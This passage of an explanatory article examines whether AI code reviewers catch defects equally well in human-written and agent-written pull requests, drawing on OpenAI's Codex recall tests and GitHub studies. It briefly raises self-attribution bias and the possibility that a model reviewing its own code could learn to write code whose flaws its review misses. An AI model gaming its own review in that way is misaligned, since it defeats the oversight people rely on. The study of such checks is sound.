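# Do AI code reviewers judge human-written and AI-written code alike?

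## What does an AI code reviewer do, and how could authorship change its judgement?

Code review means checking a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. On GitHub, the largest host of software projects, the author submits the change as a pull request, which others read, comment on, and then either merge into the project or reject. People used to do both the writing and the reviewing, but AI models now do a good deal of each. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and submits code with little line-by-line human input. An AI code reviewer is a model that reads a code change and reports defects, scores the change, or recommends approval or rejection. Few people have directly measured whether such a reviewer finds defects equally well in human-written and AI-written code, including code it wrote itself.

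The question has become pressing because AI now drafts so much code. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to company data reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The figure counts first drafts rather than lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. Some companies report higher figures for their own code. Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April, but *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the share across the industry remains unmeasured.

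Reviewing has moved more slowly. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed work records from more than 700 software companies, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises their results. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some AI tool for code review, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. The average time from submission to merge rose by 49% after companies introduced coding agents, which gives them a reason to automate review too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so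 the AI reviewer is usually one of several checks.

### One pull request, from diff to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to accept discount coupons. The author changes one line in the function that adds up an order:

```diff
 def order_total(order):
     total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
-    return total
+    return total * (1 - order.coupon.percent / 100)
```

This is the diff, which shows the lines a change removes, marked with a minus sign, and the lines it adds, marked with a plus sign. The author opens a pull request with the diff and a one-sentence description. The project's automatic tests pass because every order in them happens to have a coupon. Then the AI reviewer reads the change.

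Nobody could tell from the diff alone whether the new line is right, because that depends on code elsewhere in the repository, the full collection of the project's files. If an order without a coupon has nothing stored under `coupon`, the program crashes when it looks up the discount, and customers without coupons cannot pay. The line is fine if another file gives every such order a coupon worth zero percent. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a similar real case. One of the reviewers in GitHub's Copilot warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

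Access to the repository therefore matters a good deal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 model the whole repository and the ability to run code, and found that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight leading models only the diff, and the models found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. With no full-repository figure here for comparison, that range does not show how much of the shortfall came from missing context. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, criticized existing tests of AI reviewers for often lacking complete project context, and built a set of 1,000 manually verified pull requests that includes it.

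In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the OpenAI work, Trębacz (2025) pointed out that a reviewer still will not know what the developer intended and often cannot see the full environment in which the code runs, so it has to make calculated guesses. It may not know, for example, that the shop plans to give everyone a coupon next week. Such guesses are one way a reviewer's expectations about the author could affect the result.

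In the shop example, the reviewer finds that orders start out with no coupon and posts a comment on the new line saying that checkout will crash for these orders. The author can fix the line, reply that the comment is wrong, or ignore it. The author adds a check for a missing coupon and pushes a second version. Someone with the authority then approves the pull request and merges it.

Besides comments, its most visible output, a reviewer can produce a score and a decision to approve or reject the change. The score estimates how likely the change is to be correct or how much risk it carries. Developers of coding models use such automated scores during training to reward good code. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive grader in training, because a missed error matters more there than a false alarm. For a reviewer that interrupts people at work, they consider false alarms the greater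 problem. Approval decisions matter most when no person checks the change afterwards. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most low-risk changes at the company ship without any human review, which leaves only automated checks to stop a faulty one.

Authorship could affect one of these outputs but not the others. For example, a reviewer might write the same comment about the coupon line whoever submitted it, but rate the risk at 6 out of 10 for a person and 4 for an agent. If the project blocks everything above 5, the agent's version would merge with the crash in it. A study that counted only comments would find no difference.

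### Hits, misses and false alarms

We can measure how good a reviewer is only if we know which changes are defective. The invented counts below cover 200 human-written changes, of which 100 are sound and 100 have exactly one defect each. We assume that whenever the reviewer flags a defective change, it names the actual defect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a defect | 60 | 40 | 100 |
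| Sound changes | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes that each contain one defect and 100 sound changes. It reports 60 of the real defects and wrongly reports a defect in 10 of the sound changes. Recall is the share of real defects that it reports, here 60%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real defects, here 60 of 70, or about 86%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes in which it reports a defect, here 10%. The same ten mistakes affect both precision and the false-alarm rate, but precision also depends on how many changes were defective.

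Real projects don't come with a complete list of their defects. GitHub's ReviewBench, a public test of AI reviewers on 219 pull requests, therefore assembles a list of known issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, as Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains. Recall on such a test is the share of these known issues that a reviewer finds, so a defect that every source missed is not counted. If AI-written code has more such defects, measured recall on it will look better than it is.

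Precision and recall also trade off, since a reviewer that reports every suspicion will catch more issues but be wrong more often. GitHub sells several tiers of Copilot review. According to estimates from GitHub's tests, reported by Help Net Security, the most thorough tier, Max, caught 67% of issues. The middle tier, Balanced, caught 61%, but 75% of its comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of any tier.

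Trębacz and colleagues write the trade-off as a sum. A comment is worth posting to the extent that this quantity is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a made-up example, catching the coupon crash saves 100 minutes, reading and checking the comment takes 10, and a wrong comment does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. Commenting is then worthwhile when the probability that the comment is correct exceeds (10 + 20) / (100 + 20), or 25%. A reviewer doesn't need to do this arithmetic explicitly, because its training and instructions set a threshold. Wherever that threshold is, a small difference in probability near it can determine whether the reviewer comments. With a threshold of 25%, a reviewer that gives the crash a 30% chance in a colleague's code and a 20% chance in an agent's will report it only in the colleague's code.

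### The authorship gap

The authorship gap is the difference in the reviewer's behaviour between human-written and AI-written code that matches in task and in defect. For defective code it is a difference in recall:

P(flag | defect, human author) − P(flag | defect, AI author)

The vertical bar means "given": the first term is the probability of a flag given that the change has a defect and a person wrote it. Sound code has a counterpart, a difference in false-alarm rates:

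P(flag | sound, human author) − P(flag | sound, AI author)

A positive value in the first formula means that the reviewer catches more defects in human code, and a positive value in the second means that it raises more false alarms on human code. Both values are needed to interpret the reviewer's behaviour. Suppose AI agents carry out the same 200 tasks, with the same 100 defects, and the reviewer now flags 50 of the defective changes and 5 of the sound ones. The recall gap is 10 percentage points and the false-alarm gap is 5. That pattern fits a reviewer with a higher threshold for reporting problems in AI-written code, and lowering the threshold might let it catch the defects it missed. If it had flagged 50 defective changes and still 10 sound ones, the problem would be more serious, because the reviewer would be worse at telling defective code from sound code when AI wrote it, and changing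 the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other.

In the milder case, precision rises from 86% to 91% (50 of 55), even though the reviewer misses ten more defects. A team that looked only at the quality of the comments would conclude that the reviewer does better on AI-written code. The action rate, the share of comments after which the author changes the code, has the same weakness because it covers only the comments the reviewer made. It also depends on the author, since an agent might act on a wrong comment that a person would have disputed.

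Merge rates are even less direct evidence of whether authorship affects a reviewer's judgement. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report, about 90% of pull requests with agent involvement merged within two weeks in September 2026, against about 86% of the others. In February, the others had the higher rate. Reviewers may have become lenient towards agents, but it is equally possible that the agents improved or that people now give them easier jobs. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) describes GitHub's figures as counts of activity, with no assessment of quality, so they cannot supply the "given a defect" half of the formula.

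### How authorship could reach the verdict

Sometimes the code itself differs. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. Suppose that a person only adds the coupon line, while an agent also reorganises the file that defines an order. In the agent's version, the same crash depends on two edits in two places, and a reviewer has to connect them to see it. The reviewer could miss the crash without knowing who wrote the change, and would miss it just as often if a person had made the same two edits. The definition of the gap therefore requires matching, because otherwise a difference in recall may only reflect a difference in the size of the changes.

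A reviewer might also be told, or infer, who the author is. If someone submits the same coupon diff from a developer's account and then from an account with "bot" in its name, changing nothing else, any systematic difference between the reviews has to come from the label. These labels are unreliable. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, a tally of AI activity on the site, counts only the pull requests that a bot account opened, so it misses changes that an agent wrote but a developer submitted. A reviewer that relies on the account name would also take those changes for human-written. Even without a name, a model might infer the author from the style of the comments or the wording of the description.

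Sometimes the reviewer also wrote the code. GitHub's Copilot coding agent checks its own changes for quality issues before it hands over the pull request, tries to fix any it finds, and reports what it did in the summary, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). If the model wrote the coupon line on the assumption that every order has a coupon, it may well make the same assumption when it reviews the line. This shared blind spot can occur without favouritism. Self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, would add to the problem. Trębacz also raises the possibility that the model in OpenAI's system, which both writes and reviews code, could learn to write code whose problems its own review does not catch.

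An agent's pull request in ordinary use may well involve all of these routes at once. A raw difference in results does not show which one produced it. The remedies also differ, since hiding the account name would address a label effect but not a blind spot.

### When the code changes under the reviewer

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that it may explain why OpenAI's deployed reviewer recovered known bugs more often in human-written code. The term covers several situations with different consequences for a reviewer. Below, x stands for everything the reviewer can see of a change, and y for whether the change has a defect.

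In the simplest case, only the inputs change. The distribution of code changes, P(x), shifts, while the probability that a given change is broken, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the reviewer might see more sprawling, multi-file changes than it did in training. What it learned is still true, but it has had less practice on these changes, so its recall on them may be lower.

The frequency of defects, P(y), can also shift with authorship, even if defective changes look the same whoever wrote them, and so do sound ones. Help Net Security cites a finding by New Relic, a software-monitoring company, that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as engineers' code. The engineers' code had been through peer review, so this is a poor guide to how often each kind of author makes mistakes in a first draft. As an illustration, though, suppose that 100 of 1,000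 human-written changes are defective, compared with 200 of 1,000 AI-written ones. The reviewer from the table, with its 60% recall and 10% false-alarm rate, would make 60 correct reports and 90 false ones on the human-written changes, for a precision of 40%. On the AI-written changes it would make 120 correct reports and 80 false ones, for a precision of 60%. Developers would therefore find its comments on AI-written code much more trustworthy, even though the authorship gap is zero in both recall and false-alarm rate.

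The most troublesome situation is a change in P(y | x), the link between how code looks and whether it has defects. Among human authors, careful comments, consistent names and a full set of tests may be signs that someone took their time, so a model trained on human code could reasonably learn to associate tidiness with correctness. If an agent produces the same neat comments and thorough-looking tests on every change, whether or not the code works, tidiness doesn't help predict defects, and a reviewer that still relies on it will pass broken code. Trębacz says that training should be agnostic about whether code comes from a human or an AI agent, since a reviewer that depended on the difference would not scale as agents write more of the code. Removing the author's name from the training data would not be enough to achieve this, because in this case the misleading cue is in the code.

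## How does code written by AI agents differ from code written by people?

AI-written code differs from human code in ways that depend on the model, the programming language and the task. Some researchers give a model the description of a function that a person has already written, then compare the two versions. This keeps the task the same, but the model works outside any real project. Other researchers compare pull requests that agents and people submitted to the same repositories. These pull requests are much closer to what an AI code reviewer judges, but the tasks vary and researchers have to infer who wrote what.

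### The same function from a person and a model

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 GitHub repositories. They paired each function with versions that three AI models wrote from its name, its inputs and a short description of what it does. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). It is certain which model wrote each AI version, but none of the models worked as a coding agent. Each wrote the function in one go, without seeing the repository or running tests.

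The models' functions were about half as long as people's, averaging 6.6 lines compared with 12.8 in Python, and 11.4 compared with 26.4 in C. They also had fewer branches, the points where a program can take different paths. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling and unusual cases that the human versions covered. They couldn't confirm this because they had no tests to check whether the shorter functions did the same job.

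Static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it, looked for defects, and a separate scanner looked for security weaknesses. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| Author | Python, any warning | Java, any warning | C, any warning | Python, security | Java, security | C, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% | 46% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
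| OpenAI model | 39% | 35% | 42% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 49% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 46% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Human-written code never ranks highest or lowest for general warnings. In Java, Qwen's code and DeepSeek's code differ from each other more than either differs from human-written code, so an average for "AI code" would not describe either model's code.

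A warning also doesn't necessarily mean the code has a bug. Nearly half the warnings on human-written Python came from one rule against using parts of an object that are marked as internal, and many projects break that rule on purpose. The models often declared an input and never used it, which accounted for 32% of the warnings on DeepSeek's C code, compared with 8% on human-written C. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the models, because it compares their first drafts with code that people had already accepted into a project.

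The security results are more worrying, at least in Python and Java, where the scanner flagged more functions from each of the three models than from people, though the gap was small for Qwen in Python. Many of the extra findings in Python were command injection, a weakness that lets an attacker slip commands into text that the program passes to the operating system. The scanner found 13,419 cases in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 in people's. In C, however, people's code had the most high-severity findings, mainly because it more often risked writing past the end of a block of memory. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), concluded that AI-generated code had more high-severity vulnerabilities, but it covered only Python and Java.

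Some of these differences may already be out of date. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Its functions were 79% to 99% as long as people's, depending on the language, and drew 933 general warnings in total, compared with 947 for the human versions. But 30% of its functions had a security finding, compared with 23% of the human versions, and the gap was widest in Python (28% against 15.5%). The researchers had picked tasks on which at least two of the older models made the same kinds of mistakes, so these percentages don't describe ordinary code. Still, brevity looks like a trait of older models, but the security problem seems to remain in this newer one.

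There is less evidence on duplication and comments. The older models used 85% to 88% as many distinct names and symbols as people did across the whole collection. A statistical analysis also grouped the models' code together and apart from people's code in all three languages, and classifiers of AI-written code exploit this sort of regularity. But repetitive wording isn't the same as duplicated code, and Improta and colleagues removed comments before comparing styles, so their comparison doesn't cover them.

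### Pull requests from the same repositories

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset described by Li, Zhang and Hassan in *AIDev* (2026). It holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers often use a smaller set of 33,596, from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 21,799 of these came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code. The pull requests in this smaller set date from December 2024 to July 2025, so an average over them mostly reflects Codex as it was more than a year ago.

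*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev recognises agents by their accounts, by labels that their platforms add, and by information attached to their commits (the saved steps that make up a pull request). An agent that leaves none of these traces will look like a person. Even visible traces can be unreliable. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which uses a different dataset, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb discarded 38% of 4.6 million candidates, nearly always because the only sign of an agent was the name of the branch, the working copy that holds the change. Users can choose that name. If agents' work ends up in the human group, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

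Finding a fair human comparison is difficult too. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, took its human pull requests from the same popular repositories as the agents'. But *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) points out that AIDev supplies little about the human pull requests beyond the repository and the type of task, so researchers must collect the rest. For *VeeReview* (2026), 2,194 of 3,760 sampled agent pull requests had no eligible human match in the same repository, so matched comparisons can leave out more than half of the agents' work. The human outcomes in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) also came from a later download than the agents'. Without a common cut-off for both groups, a human pull request could have eleven extra months to reach a decision.

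*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects. The researchers divided the period of agent activity in each repository into four equal parts and drew as many human pull requests as agent ones from each part. This controls for the project and roughly for time, but not for the task. They identified pull requests by Codex, Copilot and Cursor from branch names, which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb consider too weak as evidence on their own.

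The table compares each agent's pull requests with people's. Each number is the chance that a random agent pull request has more of the measured quantity than a random human one, minus the chance that it has less. A value of 0.29 means the agent's has more in about 64 of 100 such pairs.

| Agent | Lines changed | Files changed | Commits | Discussion comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
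| Devin | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.34 | +0.37 |
| Cursor | −0.04 | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| Codex | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| Copilot | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

Claude Code and Devin tended to make larger changes than people, and Copilot smaller ones. Most of the other differences in size are negligible. The last column is harder to interpret because some comments on an agent's pull request are instructions to the agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates these instructions from ordinary review.

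An AI reviewer's comments also vary with which agent wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on Claude Code's pull requests suggested restructuring the code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. They caution that differences between the pull requests could explain this, which seems plausible because Claude Code's changes tend to be much larger. They had no human-written pull requests for comparison.

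Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also traced later bugs to the changes that introduced them. Agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to have introduced a bug, and possibly less likely, though most differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring for anyone who uses the merged code, but it is less informative about the code reviewers receive, because the sample contains only merged pull requests. Review had already removed or repaired some of the bad ones, so an agent could submit far more broken code than a person and still do as well in this comparison.

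*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that after merging, developers modify agent-written code less often than human code. When they do modify it, they usually do so to correct it, whereas changes to human code more often adapt it to new needs. This could mean that agents' code has more hidden faults, or just that people give agents tasks whose requirements rarely change.

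*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests matched the commits almost as well as people's did, with similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.88 respectively. These scores are averages, so a minority of agents' descriptions may still claim something the code doesn't do. The paper also found higher turnover of named parts of the code, such as functions, in agents' work than in people's (7.33% against 4.10%).

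The evidence on agents' tests and documentation comes from reviewers' comments. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests by topic. About 38% concerned whether the code worked or how it implemented a feature, 11% concerned documentation, and 5% to 6% concerned tests. Comments about tests were somewhat more common on rejected pull requests than on merged ones. Without the same count for human pull requests, we can't tell whether agents write worse tests or reviewers ask for more tests no matter who wrote the code.

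### Rejection is a poor measure of defects

Agents' pull requests are merged less often than people's, but that doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests written with Claude Code were merged less often than human-written ones from the same developers and projects. This comparison is unusually close because the same people submitted both kinds. Merge rates also differ widely between agents. After adjusting for the repository, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated the probability of merging at 84% for Claude Code and 43% for Devin.

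But many rejections have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. Only 36% showed a technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31% had other visible causes, including duplicate work and inactivity, and the remaining 33% had no visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 pull requests and found similar problems, including unwanted features and a lack of engagement from reviewers. Some agents never finished the job. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) describes a case in which Copilot stopped because the user had reached a request limit.

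The reasons bug fixes go unmerged also vary by agent. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged fixes failed tests, while 27 of Devin's 50 were closed for inactivity. For Copilot, the most common reason was that another pull request had already solved the problem. This applied to 47 of its 148 unmerged fixes, and a reviewer might have been right to approve all 47.

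### How these differences could mislead a reviewer

Tidiness may be a sign of care in human code but not in an agent's. Improta and colleagues tested part of this idea by measuring how predictable each function's structure was, given the same author's other code, and whether more predictable functions had fewer warnings after adjusting for length. In human code, less predictable functions had very slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern. In Python code by DeepSeek and Qwen, less predictable functions had fewer warnings (correlations of −0.18 and −0.14), because the most predictable ones were often templates that repeated the same flaws.

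A reviewer that had learned from human code to treat regular structure as a sign of sound code could therefore drop a valid comment on a very regular function from Qwen. Measurements show that regularity indicates something different in Qwen's code than in human code, but the result is weak and concerns warnings such as unused inputs. It is conjecture that any AI reviewer relies on regularity in this way.

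Developers also worry that a model presents every part of a change as equally certain, even though its confidence may have varied a lot from one part to another. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from workshops with 17 practitioners who review model-written changes. A person might have left a note saying "not sure about this bit", and a reviewer could start there. These are people's opinions about their own reviewing, so they only suggest something to test in AI reviewers.

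Missing code could be harder to notice than wrong code. In the coupon shop, a person might add a check that rejects discounts above 100%. If the limit in that check is wrong, the reviewer can find the mistake by reading the line. An agent might leave the check out, so that every line in its diff looks fine and the reviewer has to realize that a check is missing. The shorter functions from older models make this kind of omission plausible, but Improta and colleagues only inferred that the models had left out such checks. Claude Opus 4.8's functions are close to human length, which suggests that the problem may be shrinking.

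A call to a function that doesn't exist is a stranger kind of mistake. Suppose that an agent writes this line to exclude expired coupons:

```python
if order.coupon.is_valid_on(today):
```

An AI agent might write code that calls `is_valid_on` on a coupon when no such function exists. People seldom submit code with this mistake, because they usually look a function up before using it and notice the error when they run the program. A reviewer that has mostly seen human code could therefore learn to assume that a plausible call is real, and check whether the dates are correct but miss that the line will crash. Searching the repository or running a test that reaches the line would reveal the error, so the risk is greatest when the reviewer sees only the diff and no test covers the code. Improta and colleagues mention invented functions as an error that reviewers are unprepared for, but they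 did not count them. It is still conjecture that AI agents make this error more often than people do, and that AI reviewers miss it as a result.

The description of a pull request can mislead a reviewer in a similar way. For example, an agent's description might say that the code refuses expired coupons, when the code checks the date only after applying the discount. A reviewer that reads the description first would expect a date check, and on finding one with a fitting name, it could conclude that the description is accurate. People write inaccurate descriptions too, and the similarity scores give little reason to think that agents are much worse on average. In the workshops, though, a mismatch between what the developer wanted and what the model wrote was the second most common topic, with 8 mentions, behind broken code with 13. Testing this mechanism would require changing the description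 while keeping the code fixed, which none of these studies did.

If long changes are harder to review, the size differences should lead reviewers to miss more problems in Claude Code's pull requests than in people's, and fewer in Copilot's. A study that pooled the agents could average out these opposite gaps and report no difference between AI-written and human-written code.

### How the defect rate changes a reviewer's apparent quality

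A reviewer can also look better or worse on agents' code without being misled at all, because its precision depends on how many changes are defective. If d is that share, the earlier reviewer with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has

precision = (0.6 × d) / (0.6 × d + 0.1 × (1 − d))

The table applies this to two invented batches of 1,000 changes. Each change has at most one defect and, as before, any flag on a defective change identifies the actual defect.

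| | 10% of changes defective | 30% of changes defective |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects reported | 60 | 180 |
| False alarms | 90 | 70 |
| Precision | 40% | 72% |
| Defects missed | 40 | 120 |
| Share of unflagged changes that are defective | 4.7% | 16% |

The reviewer performs equally well on both batches. Comparing the batches takes only arithmetic, but finding out which one resembles the agents' code takes an experiment. The answer probably depends on the agent and on whether someone counts defects before or after review. If the agents' code resembles the second batch, a team might notice that the reviewer's comments on agents' pull requests are unusually reliable and start to trust its approvals too. That would be a mistake, because a change that the reviewer passes without comment is more than three times as likely to be broken in the second batch as in the first.

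## Does a reviewer catch as many defects in AI-written code?

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from OpenAI, where the Codex model reviews both its own pull requests and those written by the company's engineers. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues compared its reviews of the two kinds of code in two ways, and the results are hard to reconcile.

In one comparison from everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The report doesn't include the share of human-written pull requests that drew a comment, so we can't tell whether the reviewer commented more or less often on Codex's work.

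The other comparison was a controlled test on issues in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The researchers had GPT-5.1-Codex review the code and counted how many of these issues it found. It consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in code written by Codex.

They repeated this test with different thinking budgets, which limit how much intermediate text a model can write, and so how much it can check, before it answers. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

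The report nevertheless concludes that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's pull requests, based on how often the reviewer raises issues that authors act on. Trębacz and colleagues call this a practical proxy, since they have no clean direct measurement, and they acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests differ. "Similarly effective" seems a fair description of the comments, because 46% isn't far below 53%, but it is harder to reconcile with the recall test. A reviewer can post comments of nearly equal quality on both kinds of code and still miss more of the defects in one of them.

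The thinking-budget result suggests that the defects in Codex's code took more work to find. If an agent had spread the coupon mistake over two files, a reviewer with a large thinking budget might still connect the two parts, but one with a small budget would be more likely to miss the mistake. This is only a guess about OpenAI's data, because the researchers didn't match the two sets of issues for size or difficulty. If it's right, a team that saves money by lowering the thinking budget would lose more recall on agents' code than on its developers' code.

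### Why the action rate cannot settle it

The 46% and 53% are action rates, so they leave out every defect the reviewer missed. The invented counts below show how much this matters. In this example, authors fix every real defect the reviewer reports and ignore every false alarm.

| Code under review | Real defects | Defects found | False alarms | Action rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 200 | 120 | 106 | 53% | 60% |
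| Agent-written, much lower recall | 200 | 80 | 94 | 46% | 40% |
| Agent-written, equal recall | 300 | 180 | 211 | 46% | 60% |
| Agent-written, higher recall | 200 | 160 | 188 | 46% | 80% |

On the human-written code, 120 of the reviewer's 226 comments are right, an action rate of 53%. The three agent-written rows all have an action rate of 46%, but the reviewer finds 40% of the defects in one of them and 80% in another. OpenAI's two action rates are compatible with any of these three rows. They would also be compatible with a reviewer that had become much worse at finding defects in Codex's code, provided that its false alarms had fallen along with the number of defects it found.

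The action rate is even harder to interpret with real authors, because they sometimes ignore correct comments. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. People may also act on fewer of the correct comments on AI-written code. For example, a developer might close an agent's faulty pull request and ask for a new one rather than repair it. Suppose that 60% of the reviewer's comments are correct on both kinds of code, and that people act on 88% of the correct comments on their own code but 77% of those on Codex's. The action rates would be 53% and 46%, even though the reviewer was equally accurate on both.

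Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite difference on GitHub in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. AI reviewers' conversations led directly to a related change 30.9% of the time when an agent wrote the code, compared with 24.5% when a human did. However, nearly all the agents reviewing agent-written code were reviewing their own pull requests.

Counting the bugs that get past review would come closer to measuring what a reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged pull requests that later need a bug fix, but they don't separate human code from Codex's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) does separate them, in a study of one company that told its developers to double their output. Within a week of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository about 5 percentage points more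 often than after other pull requests. But they also opened pull requests for new features about 5 points more often, which suggests that they were just busier. The increase in fixes exceeded the increase in features by an estimated 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce.

So bugs at this company don't seem to have got through noticeably more often in AI-written code, but the evidence is weak. The researchers didn't know which files each pull request touched, so a later "fix" may have had nothing to do with the earlier change. The result also depends on everything that happened before the merge, including tests and the author's own checks, so it doesn't show how well any one reviewer did.

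### The known issues came from an earlier reviewer

OpenAI's recall test avoids the main problem with action rates because it starts from defects that people have confirmed. But it includes only defects that an earlier version of the reviewer had found. The test leaves out any that version missed, and those may be the defects we most want to know about.

Suppose, for example, that human-written and agent-written code each contain 100 defects, and that the earlier reviewer found 60 in the human-written code and 40 in the agent-written code. The test set then consists of the 100 defects that the reviewer found.

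| | Human-written | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 100 | 100 |
| Defects the earlier reviewer found | 60 | 40 |
| Of those, defects the new reviewer finds | 54 | 32 |
| Recall on the test set | 90% | 80% |

The test shows a gap of 10 percentage points. The true gap depends on how many defects the new reviewer finds among those the old one missed. If it finds 8 of the 40 missed defects in human code and 6 of the 60 in agents' code, its recall across all defects is 62% for human code and 38% for agents' code, a gap of 24 points. If it instead finds 30 of the 60 in agents' code, its recall is 62% for both and the gap disappears.

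I think the wider gap is more likely to be typical than the vanishing one, because successive versions of a model probably share many blind spots.

The opposite could happen if the new version had trained on far more agent-written code than the old one. The test can't distinguish these cases. Trębacz and colleagues note a related limit in that when the reviewer reports something that isn't on the list, a person has to check whether it is a real defect or a false alarm.

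Relying on developers to confirm issues could also bias the test. They know their own code well and can confirm subtle problems in it, but they might confirm only the obvious ones in code that Codex wrote. The confirmed issues in agent-written code would then be easier to catch, and recall on them should have been higher. OpenAI found that it was lower, so this bias, if it exists, would mean that the real gap is larger than the measured one.

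The recall test is still the best evidence that a modern reviewer catches a smaller share of defects in AI-written code. It comes from one company and one family of models, and the report shows the results as curves but doesn't include the number of issues they cover. Because Codex reviewed its own code, the test can't show whether a reviewer misses more defects in AI-written code generally or only in code written by the same model.

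### Eight older models judge the same problems

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as judges of code in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, three sizes of DeepSeek Coder and three of CodeLlama. People and models had solved the same programming problems, which removes some of the differences between everyday pull requests. All eight judges are far behind current reviewers, so their scores don't indicate how well reviewers perform now. The pattern in the scores still matters because it is easy to misread as a strong preference for AI-written code.

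Each model wrote functions for CoderEval, a set of problems drawn from real software projects. It then judged its own functions, the other models' functions, and the human-written solutions that come with the problems. For each function, the model received a description of the task, the function's name and inputs, and the code. It had to decide whether the code was correct without running it or seeing the rest of the project.

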